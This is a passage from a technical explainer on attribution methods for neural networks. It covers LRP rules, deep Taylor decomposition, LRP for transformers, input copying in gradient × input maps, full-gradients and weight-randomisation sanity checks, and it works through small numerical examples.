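where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise.

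For pixels between 0 and 1, the z^B rule credits a pixel with a positive weight for being brighter than black, and a pixel with a negative weight for being darker than white. Suppose the weights are 4 and −2 and the pixels are 0.75 and 0.5. The neuron's sum is 3 − 1 = 2, and the basic rule would divide a relevance of 2 into 3 and −1. Under z^B the modified contributions are 3 and 1, so the pixels get 1.5 and 0.5, which still sum to 2. The second pixel counts as evidence for the class because a brighter one would have reduced the neuron's sum further.

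### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had no theory for choosing between the many rules that satisfy their constraints. Their alternative, Taylor decomposition, is hard to apply to a whole network because it needs a suitable image with a score of zero. They note that a local search tends to find an image that looks identical to the original, which makes the explanation uninformative, while a search along the line to an image of another class can pass through images unlike any photograph. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces the intractable Taylor expansion of the whole network with a simple one at each neuron.

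The neuron with contributions 6, 2 and −3 has an output of 5 and a relevance of 10, so we can treat its relevance as twice its output. We look for a root point, a set of input values at which the output is zero. Suppose we reach it by shrinking the two inputs with positive contributions by the same fraction t. The output is zero when 8(1 − t) − 3 = 0, so t = 5/8. The first contribution has then fallen by 3.75 and the second by 1.25. Doubling these gives 7.5 and 2.5, which are the messages of LRP-α1β0.

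If we instead shrink all three inputs to zero, the contributions change by 6, 2 and −3, and doubling these changes gives the messages of the basic rule. Restricting the root point to permitted pixel values gives the z^B rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) says that the ε and γ rules can also be interpreted in this way.

This connects the rules to ordinary calculus, but choosing a rule now means choosing a root point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) argues that there is no principled way to choose one, so a user could justify almost any rule. A suitable root point may not exist. If our neuron also had a bias of 4, it would still output −3 + 4 = 1 with its two positive inputs at zero.

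### Biases and the equivalence with gradient × input

So far the neuron has had no bias. Bach and colleagues' rule for multilayer networks includes the bias in the denominator, so the messages to the inputs add up to

relevance of the neuron · (1 − bias / weighted sum including the bias)

If our neuron has a relevance of 10 and a bias of 5, its sum is 10. The inputs get 6, 2 and −3 units of relevance, and the other 5 stay with the bias. With a negative bias, the inputs get more relevance in total than the neuron has. A bias of −2.5, for example, makes the sum 2.5, so the inputs get 24, 8 and −12, which add up to 20.

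Counting the bias in the denominator is what makes the basic rule equivalent to gradient × input in a ReLU network. Suppose that in some layer each neuron's relevance equals its activation aj multiplied by the derivative ∂S/∂aj. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself. If zj is the weighted sum including the bias, the message from neuron j to input i is

(ai·wij / zj) · aj · ∂S/∂aj

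The ratio aj/zj is 1 if the ReLU is active, because its output then equals its input, and 0 if it is inactive. This matches the ReLU's derivative, so adding up the messages to input i reproduces the chain rule and gives ai·∂S/∂ai. The same relationship therefore holds in each layer below, down to the pixels.

Ancona and colleagues' proof for ε-LRP assumes that ε is negligible. The rule in their main text puts the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input, but their proof counts it once. The result also shows that division by a small sum is less of a problem in a ReLU network under this rule, because a neuron's relevance shrinks along with its output and the ratio between them stays equal to a derivative. Division by a small sum is still a problem with sigmoids, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Ancona and colleagues found that, with sigmoids,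 ε-LRP concentrated its values on a few pixels and failed to produce meaningful maps.

ε-LRP therefore does not solve the saturation problem. In the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the hidden ReLU receives −1 at (1, 1) and outputs 0. The output neuron adds this 0 to a bias of 1, so ε-LRP assigns the entire score to the bias and 0 to each pixel. The αβ and γ rules can't help, because reweighting a zero contribution leaves it at zero.

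To get the score down to the pixels, Bach and colleagues allow the bias's relevance to be spread over the neuron's inputs. If every bias is divided equally, the hidden neuron gets the output neuron's full relevance of 1. The hidden neuron's sum is −1, from two pixel contributions of −1 each and a bias of 1. Each pixel's contribution plus half the bias is −0.5, and dividing by the sum of −1 gives each pixel a relevance of 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

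The methods can disagree at other inputs. At (2, 0), the score is still 1, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both assign all of it to x1. Equal spreading assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2, even though x2 is zero, because it gives x2 half the hidden neuron's bias regardless of x2's value.

A third option is to leave the bias out of the denominator and divide all the relevance in proportion to the inputs' contributions. This preserves the total at most neurons but requires dividing 0 by 0 at the saturated output neuron. The constraints in the original definition require the pixel values to add up to the score, but whether they do depends on how an implementation handles biases. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) accordingly describes the output of LRP as an approximate decomposition of the prediction.

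In ReLU networks, missing relevance and saturation relative to a black image both come from the biases. Without biases, multiplying all the pixels by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number, so the score never levels off on the way from a black image to the input. This is also why gradient × input is additive in ReLU networks without biases.

### Different rules at different depths

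The constraints apply to each layer separately, so different layers can use different rules. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that the basic rule usually gives a noisy map when applied throughout a network, so people generally use it only in the layers near the output.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) recommends the basic rule near the output, where neurons combine many concepts, because it stays close to the function the network computes. It recommends the ε-rule in the middle layers to remove small and erratic contributions, and the γ-rule near the pixels to spread relevance over a whole feature instead of a few isolated points. Sarpong and Commey reverse this advice by assigning the γ-rule to the upper layers.

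Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a similar composite in 2020. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), it applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule to the convolutional ones. An extended version uses a flat rule in the lowest layers, which divides relevance evenly regardless of the contributions. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* reports that the composite's map changes with the class being explained, which may not happen when the z⁺-rule is used throughout. This is probably because the fully connected layers can still pass negative relevance down, and LRP-α1β0 preserves the sign of the relevance it receives.

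Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used a composite of this kind on a GoogLeNet that recognises tumours in microscope images. They applied the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the classification layer and LRP-α1β0 in the convolutional layers. High relevance fell mostly on cell nuclei and the surrounding cytoplasm. For all three tumour types, the maps were better than chance at picking out the cancer cells that a pathologist had marked.

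Hägele and colleagues also treat the sum of relevance in each image patch as the classifier's evidence for that patch, so that they can compare patches within a larger image. With ε = 1, this is only roughly true, because the stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance and makes weakly classified patches look even weaker. If we ignore the bias, a score of 4 loses a fifth of its relevance, while a score of 0.25 loses four fifths.

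Sarpong and Commey say that composites are empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* is more sceptical, calling the properties behind the 2019 recommendations vague and pointing out that the composite relies on the particular structure of convolutional networks. It also quotes Montavon and colleagues' advice to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". That is a poor way to choose a map meant to show what the network did, because people can easily prefer a clean map that matches their expectations to a messier but more accurate one. The advice may still be sensible for presenting a map.

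### Merging batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation. After training, this layer subtracts a fixed mean, divides by a fixed standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This step is linear, so it can be merged into the preceding convolution by multiplying the convolution's weights by a constant and adjusting its bias, without changing the network's scores.

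The merger can still change an LRP map. Suppose our three contributions, 6, 2 and −3, go into a batch normalisation layer that multiplies their sum by −2 and adds 13, giving an output of 3. If relevance passes through this layer unchanged, the z⁺-rule gives it all to the first two inputs, even though they lowered the output. After merging, the contributions are −12, −4 and 6, and the z⁺-rule correctly gives all the relevance to the third input.

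*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) explains this dependence as a failure of implementation invariance, and merges batch normalisation into adjacent layers before applying LRP. Its composite uses the z^B-rule for the first convolution and the z⁺-rule for the other convolutions. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also fuses each normalisation layer with the closest convolutional or fully connected layer.

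Merging normalisation layers into convolutions is easy in VGG networks and ResNets, where normalisation directly follows a convolution. In DenseNets, a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution, and many layers feed into each block. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), which calls the procedure model canonization, explains that one can't simply fuse the layers there. Merging makes the treatment of normalisation consistent, but it doesn't make LRP implementation invariant in general.

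### What transformers break

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. In an attention layer, the network computes "value" vectors from the tokens and updates each token with a weighted average of these value vectors. The weights come from a softmax over products of "query" and "key" vectors, so they also depend on the picture. Layer normalisation then rescales each token using the mean and standard deviation of its own entries.

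Gradient × input loses additivity in attention layers, as DeepLIFT did with products, because it too credits each factor with the whole product.

Layer normalisation causes a worse problem, which shows up even in a simplified version that only divides a vector by its length. This version turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If the score is the first entry, gradient × input gives 0.384 to the first number and −0.384 to the second, which add up to zero rather than to the score of 0.6. The sum is zero for every input because scaling the vector up or down doesn't change the output. The derivative along the vector's direction is therefore zero, and the sum of the gradient × input values is that derivative times the vector's length. The layer can't be merged into its neighbours either, because the divisor changes from picture to picture.

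The usual fix is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, the first number then gets the whole output of 3/5, or 0.6. For element-wise activation functions, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes an identity rule that passes relevance through unchanged. It also notes that early implementations of LRP for transformers applied the rules only inside attention and skipped the other main component, the fully connected blocks.

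AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) added rules for the operations inside the attention layer. It divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors and uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows how to implement the method in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient.

The softmax rule may not preserve total relevance. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) credit AttnLRP with conserving relevance through a transformer block, but in their ablation test the softmax rule retained only 0.29 of it. CP-LRP, an alternative that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values, retained 0.82. On a standard vision transformer, however, the softmax rule located the object better. CP-LRP also gives no relevance to the queries and keys, so its maps can't explain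 why the network attended to one patch more than another.

Lost relevance matters most when people add up values over groups of tokens. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use AttnLRP to compare how much image tokens and text tokens contribute to a model's answer about a picture, and find that text dominates. If the rules lose more relevance from one group than from the other, this comparison will be skewed.

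### Relevance of position

Attention treats its tokens as an unordered set, so a transformer needs another way to represent where each patch came from. Many models add a position vector to each patch's vector at the start. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods discard the relevance belonging to the position vector, which breaks conservation. Their method splits the relevance of each entry in the summed vector between patch and position, in proportion to what each contributed. If the patch contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the patch gets 6 and the position gets 2.

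Other models, mostly language models, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues give each layer's rotation matrix half the relevance of the rotated queries plus half that of the rotated keys. The rule requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP.

Bakish and colleagues report large improvements over AttnLRP and say that positional relevance alone sometimes outperforms existing methods. But the final map does not conserve the score, because they add up only the positive entries to get one value per token.

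A learned position vector is the same for every picture, so it acts much like a bias. Crediting it to the patch at that position is similar to spreading a bias over the inputs. This helps the relevance scores add up to the required total, but the credited relevance doesn't come from anything in the patch.

### HiLRP and its tests

Many newer vision transformers restrict attention to small windows, merge neighbouring patches as they go deeper, or mix attention with convolutions. Writing LRP rules for each design would be slow, so Nishankar and colleagues reduce them to four kinds of operation:

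- **Linear maps**, such as projections and convolutions, use the γ-rule, with γ = 0.25 by default.
- **Products of activations** use CP-LRP, which holds one factor constant.
- **Normalisation and gating** hold the divisor or gate constant.
- **Reindexing**, such as dividing tokens into windows, moves relevance along with the activations.

If each step conserves relevance, any sequence of steps does too. For example, merging four patches consists of a reindexing step that joins their vectors, followed by a linear map. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims for similar generality by propagating relevance through the graph of operations that the software already records to compute gradients.

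Nishankar and colleagues tested conservation on 100 images by dividing the sum of the pixel values by the logit, where a ratio of 1 means exact conservation. For comparison, they extended AttnLRP to the same networks without adding rules for the new operations. They also recorded the Pointing Game score, the fraction of images in which the highest-valued pixel falls on the object.

| Network | AttnLRP: sum / logit | AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum / logit | HiLRP: pointing |
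|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The extended AttnLRP maps locate objects well even when their values add up to zero, so a localisation test would not detect the error, but checking the sum does. A single normalisation layer missed in the software can cause this error, so HiLRP's code stops if it finds such a layer.

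HiLRP avoids totals of zero, but its pixel values are still far from summing to the logit. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the logit is missing from the sum. Nishankar and colleagues say that conservation is exact for tokens but only approximate for pixels, and they attribute the pixel-level error to the γ-rule in the first layers. Yet by their own formula, the γ-rule preserves the total for any γ, apart from a tiny stabiliser and the biases, which HiLRP does not redistribute. The biases therefore plausibly cause at least part of the loss. Nishankar and colleagues also acknowledge that on EfficientViT-B2 the total depends on γ, and that relevance inflates sharply as γ approaches zero.

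Their other main test compared the maps with Shapley values. They divided each of 50 images into segments, estimated the segments' Shapley values from 64 random orders, and measured the rank correlation between these values and each method's attributions. A correlation of 1 means that both put the segments in the same order. HiLRP scored 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated gradients scored 0.19, 0.28 and 0.28 on the same models. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients and is not designed to be additive, scored 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08.

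The confidence intervals are about ±0.06, so HiLRP and Grad-CAM are indistinguishable on the first two networks. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP is clearly better than Grad-CAM, but its interval overlaps with that of SmoothGrad, which scored 0.32. The results suggest that HiLRP ranks regions at least as well as the alternatives on these three networks. They provide little evidence about whether its values are the right size, because multiplying every value in the map by eight would not change a rank correlation.

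## How multiplying by the input copies the image into the map

An attribution map of a photograph often looks like a faint copy of the photograph, with the same outlines and textures. One reason is that gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP all use the network to compute a number for each pixel, then multiply that number by the pixel's value or by its difference from the baseline. This multiplier, the input factor, does not depend on the network, so it can put the picture's structure into the map whatever the network has learned. This artefact is called input copying.

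### A common form

Ancona and colleagues wrote the four methods in one notation, along with Occlusion-1, which resets one pixel at a time to zero. Every attribution is the product of an input factor and a second number, the network factor:

| Method | Input factor | Network factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | xi | Derivative of the score at the input |
| Integrated gradients | xi − x′i | Average derivative on the straight path from the baseline |
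| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | xi − x′i | Derivative with each activation function's slope replaced by its average slope between baseline and input |
| ε-LRP | xi | Derivative with each activation function's slope replaced by its output divided by its input |
| Occlusion-1 | xi | Average derivative as pixel i alone rises from zero to its value |

Most other LRP rules also fit this pattern. In the first layer they divide relevance in proportion to xi·wij, so everything pixel i receives has xi as a factor. The z^B-rule is an exception because it measures a pixel's distance from black for positive weights and from white for negative ones.

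Writing each attribution as the pixel's difference from the baseline times a network factor doesn't prove that the map copies the picture. Any method that gives zero to unchanged pixels has this form, because dividing a changed pixel's attribution by its difference gives the network factor. That factor also depends on the picture, which determines which ReLUs are active. The map's resemblance to the picture depends on how much the network factor varies from pixel to pixel and whether that variation has a pattern.

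### A digit multiplied by noise

Suppose the network factor has no pattern. The table below shows seven neighbouring pixels across one stroke of a handwritten digit, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For each of two imaginary networks, a coin toss sets the network factor at each pixel to 2 or −2.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
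| Network factor, network A | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Map, network A | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 2 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Network factor, network B | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Map, network B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute map, either network | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute map is twice the image, and because display software rescales brightness, a viewer would see the digit. Although the two networks have nothing in common, their maps differ only in sign, so their absolute maps are identical.

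Even if the noise also varies randomly in size, the absolute value of the product is still, on average, the pixel's value times a constant. A viewer who takes in a patch of similar pixels at once therefore sees roughly the original image, with some grain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) multiplied images by random vectors instead of the gradient and found that the structure of the input dominated the result. This was especially true for sparse inputs such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero and stay zero whatever the multiplier.

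The gradients of the deep untrained networks that Balduzzi and colleagues studied are nearly random. Training adds some structure, so the question is how much of a typical map comes from the gradient and how much from the input.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, estimated the effect of multiplying by the input by computing integrated gradients with and without that factor. When they replaced an Inception network's weights with random ones, the structural similarity between the maps from before and after was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. The pattern was similar when they averaged over ten images, still a small sample.

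Multiplying by the input had much less effect in text. A language model represents each word fragment as a long vector, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the attributions over the vector's entries to get one value per fragment. These vectors have no visual structure to copy, and the positive and negative products largely cancel in the sum. Input copying is therefore mainly a problem for images, where a viewer sees each product in its original position and recognises the shape.

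A gradient map can also copy the image without the input factor. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 convolutional filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active neurons. In a uniform area, the nearby neurons are either all active or all inactive, so the derivative is constant. Around an edge, only some are active, so the derivative changes. The plain gradient map of this network therefore traces the edges in the picture even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same happens in deeper convolutional networks.

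### Pixels that match the baseline

The black pixels in the digit example also show the reverse fault. Their attributions would be zero for any network, because their input factor is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, a map that includes the input factor can never highlight the ball, even if the network correctly recognises it.

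Additivity makes this worse because integrated gradients must assign the whole difference in score to pixels that differ from the black baseline. Only the white background differs from it, so the background also gets any part of the score difference due to the black ball. The problem is milder for a nearly black pixel, but at a brightness of 0.05, its network factor must still be twenty times as large as a white pixel's for it to look equally important.

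Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show the effect in a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, integrated gradients doesn't highlight the black parts of the animal. With a baseline of another colour, it doesn't highlight pixels of that colour. They also describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, although such a level would be fatal.

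Yet if the baseline stands for absence, a pixel that equals it is absent and should get zero, since, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, one wouldn't want a method to highlight missing features. But black is often a poor stand-in for absence. For example, a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 8s might subtract 5·g from its score for a 3, where g is the brightness of a pixel on the left that is white in an 8 and black in a 3. For a picture of a 3, a black baseline gives this pixel (0 − 0) · (−5) = 0. A white baseline gives it (0 − 1) · (−5) = 5, because the empty space is evidence for a 3 only in comparison with a picture in which it is filled.

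The blind colour also depends on how the software encodes the picture. Ancona and colleagues scaled their MNIST digits from −1 (background) to 1 (strokes), so a baseline of zero is mid-grey. The seven pixels in the table then become −1, −1, −0.4, 1, 0.6, −1 and −1. With noise of constant size, the absolute map shows the background as bright as the middle of the stroke and is darker only where the stroke fades out. The input factor copies each pixel's distance from the baseline, which matches the visible image only if the baseline is black.

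This encoding also affects what the maps can show. In one of their examples, integrated gradients gave high values to the empty space inside a handwritten zero. With a black baseline, that space would have received no attribution.

### Why an additive map must depend on the input

Multiplying by the input lets the map add up to the score, which the gradient alone can't do in the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). As long as x1 + x2 is less than 1, the ReLU is active and both derivatives are 1. The score is 0.2 at (0.1, 0.1) and 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4), but the gradient map is (1, 1) at both points, so its total can't match both scores. Multiplying by the input gives 0.1 + 0.1 at the first point and 0.4 + 0.4 at the second, which do match.

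The same applies to every ReLU network. It divides the space of possible pictures into regions, and the score is a linear function of the pixels within each region. The gradient is constant within a region while the score generally varies, so an additive map must depend on more than which region the picture is in.

Additivity alone doesn't require multiplying by each pixel's value. Dividing the score difference equally among all the pixels would also be additive and wouldn't copy the image, but the map would be a uniform grey. The dummy axiom rules out equal division because pixels with no effect would get a share. Together, the dummy axiom, additivity and linearity make the input factor unavoidable for linear classifiers.

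### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, turned this conflict into a more general theorem. They consider models that are linear within each region of input space, where the score for D inputs is w1·x1 + … + wD·xD + b. A map has weak dependence on the input if it depends only on the region's weights and bias, so that every picture in a region gets the same map. Gradient maps have this property.

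Their definition of completeness is broader than additivity. A map M(x) is complete if one function φ, the same for all networks and pictures, can recover the score from the map and the picture:

φ(M(x), x) = S(x)

In the version with a baseline, φ also receives the baseline and the baseline's map, and must recover S(x) − S(x′). Every additive map is complete, because φ can add up its values. But a complete map need not be additive. For example, the gradient map of a linear classifier is complete with a baseline, because φ can multiply each weight by xi − x′i and add the products.

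The theorem states that, for piecewise-linear models in general, no map with one value per input can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. In the proof, a region has D weights and one bias, or D + 1 numbers, while the map has only D. Under weak dependence the map depends only on those D + 1 numbers, so two different linear functions must share the same map. Completeness then requires φ to return the same score for both functions at every picture in the region, but two different linear functions can't agree on a whole region.

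The counting step needs an extra assumption, such as that the map changes continuously with the weights and bias. Without it, a map could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits. No practical heatmap does this, so the omission hardly matters.

Changing the biases in the saturating example can change the score without changing the gradient map. The networks 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2) both score 0 at (0, 0), where their derivatives are 1. At (1, 1), the derivatives are 0 in both, but the first network scores 1 and the second 1.5. No formula can recover this difference from the gradient maps of the input and the baseline, because those maps are the same for both networks. Integrated gradients does distinguish the networks, giving each pixel 0.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second.

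Because integrated gradients is complete, it can't have weak dependence, and Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this makes its maps counter-intuitive. Their example is a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when neither input exceeds 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both do, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives:

| Input | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
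| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three points lie in the same region, where the score is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, yet the ranking of the two inputs changes. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) repeats this objection to path methods.

The example is less damaging than it looks. No ReLU network can compute the function, because it jumps to 0 when only one input exceeds 1. But the following network agrees with it in both of the other regions and gets the same attributions at all three points:

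x1 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) + 3·x2 − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

Here the score is the sum of a part that depends only on x1 and a part that depends only on x2. At (1.5, 1.5), those parts are 2.5 and 3.5, which equal the attributions. A further increase in x1 would raise the score more than the same increase in x2, but x2 has contributed more so far. The ranking changes for the same reason that the two investments in Ancona and colleagues' example ranked differently by return and by contribution.

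### Full-gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a pixel map has too few numbers and propose a representation with more. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input already adds up to the score. They extend this to networks with biases by treating each bias as an additional input:

S(x) = Σ xi · ∂S/∂xi + Σ bj · ∂S/∂bj

The second sum covers every bias in every layer. They call the products bj · ∂S/∂bj bias-gradients, and these together with the ordinary derivatives ∂S/∂xi make up the full-gradient. The saturating example has two biases, both equal to 1, one in the hidden neuron and one at the output:

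| Input | x1 · derivative | x2 · derivative | Hidden bias | Output bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two inputs are in the same region and have the same derivatives and bias-gradients, so the representation has weak dependence. It is also complete, because anyone who has the picture can use it to recover the score exactly. That calculation still needs the input factor, but the explanation no longer includes it.

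"Biases" here include any constant that the network adds, such as those from the stored averages in batch normalisation. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. When they are, gradient × input can leave much of the score unexplained.

However, the numbers no longer divide the score among the pixels. At (1, 1), the output bias gets everything and the pixels get nothing, as with ε-LRP. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to an attribution that depends on a choice of baseline, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which pixels produced the score. The division among biases also depends on how the network is built. If one linear layer adds 3 and the next subtracts it, the network has bias-gradients that it wouldn't have without those two steps, although its scores are the same.

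For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret also offer a single heatmap called FullGrad. A convolutional filter applies the same bias at every position, so its bias-gradients form a small map of the image. FullGrad takes the absolute values of the gradient × input map and of every filter's bias-gradient map, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the smaller ones and adds them all. The maps from deeper layers cover the interior of an object, which gradient maps often leave empty.

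FullGrad gives up both properties that motivated it. After the absolute values and rescaling, the map no longer sums to the network's output, and a filter that contributed almost nothing can count as much as one that contributed a lot. The gradient × input term also reintroduces the input as a factor, although it is now one map among many. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge this, describing FullGrad as an approximation that, like any pixel map, is subject to their theorem.

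FullGrad did better than integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in two tests based on removing pixels. But because it loses the signs, it did poorly in Shrikumar and colleagues' test of turning one digit into another, which depends on telling positive evidence from negative. A version that kept the signs and skipped the rescaling did much better on the digit test and worse on the pixel-removal tests.

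### What a linear model says about the factor

Researchers disagree about the purpose of multiplying by the input. Ancona and colleagues hold that it makes a map show contribution instead of sensitivity. They accept that it often sharpens maps and that nobody knows how much of this sharpness comes from the image. Critics see this as the main problem. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can create an edge in the final map even if the gradient map has none, but they accept that in a linear model it makes sense to treat the product of weight and pixel value as the pixel's contribution.

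Ancona and colleagues are right about contribution, as network A from the digit example shows if we treat it as a linear classifier with the coin tosses as its weights. Its score for the seven pixels is −0.6 + 2 − 1.6 = −0.2. Blackening the third pixel raises the score by 0.6, and blackening the fourth lowers it by 2, as the map with the input factor indicates. Ranking the pixels by weight alone would put the black second pixel level with the white fourth one, even though the second adds nothing to the score.

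The critics are also right, because the classifier is random and its map still looks like a digit. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about linear models. With random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while integrated gradients returns a noisy version of the input. Their formula contains an extra factor of one half, which doesn't affect the argument. Every linear classifier would produce zeros on the black background, so the outline of the digit carries no information about which classifier produced the map. That information is in the signs and in the size of each attribution relative to the pixel's difference from the baseline.

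In a linear model, every value in the map can be correct even though the map's most striking visual feature gives no information about the model. The case for multiplying by the input is weaker in a deep network, because it no longer guarantees that each value equals the effect of removing that pixel. Integrated gradients guarantees only the sum of the values. The image's outline can appear just as easily as in a linear model, so a sharp map is poor evidence that a method has divided the score well. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the map with and without the input factor to see how much of its structure comes from the multiplication.

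## Tests that randomise the network's weights

A heatmap that explains a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests, which they call sanity checks, on this idea. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers and compared heatmaps of the same picture before and after. In the second, they trained another network of the same design on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise which picture had which label, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

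"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" usually randomised the weights cumulatively from the top down, starting with the layer that produces the logits and adding one layer at a time until it reached the layer nearest the pixels. It also tried randomising each layer on its own. The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps. The others were small convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. The networks trained on shuffled labels reached over 95% accuracy on their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

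Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps by ranking the pixels in each, once by signed value and once by absolute value, and correlating the ranks. For ImageNet they also used a measure based on the directions of edges and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares maps patch by patch using the patches' means, variances and covariance. On all of these measures, the similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was very close to zero.

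| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes, with or without SmoothGrad |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change at once, but the picture stays visible | Signs change, but the picture stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

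Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, fail. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights.

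Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure, since by SSIM on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. The claim that guided backpropagation's maps never change is too strong, because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the original code that kept these maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. But they also found that randomising the last layer of VGG-16 leaves the maps unchanged, and Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, report that guided backpropagation is insensitive to randomisation on ResNet-50 too.

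### Signs and black pixels

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the test result depends on whether the attributions are compared with or without their signs. In Inception v3 maps for an image of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

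These two numbers can be far apart. In the seven-pixel digit example from the discussion of input copying, the two unrelated networks had identical absolute maps, so the rank correlation of those maps is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed maps is −0.35.

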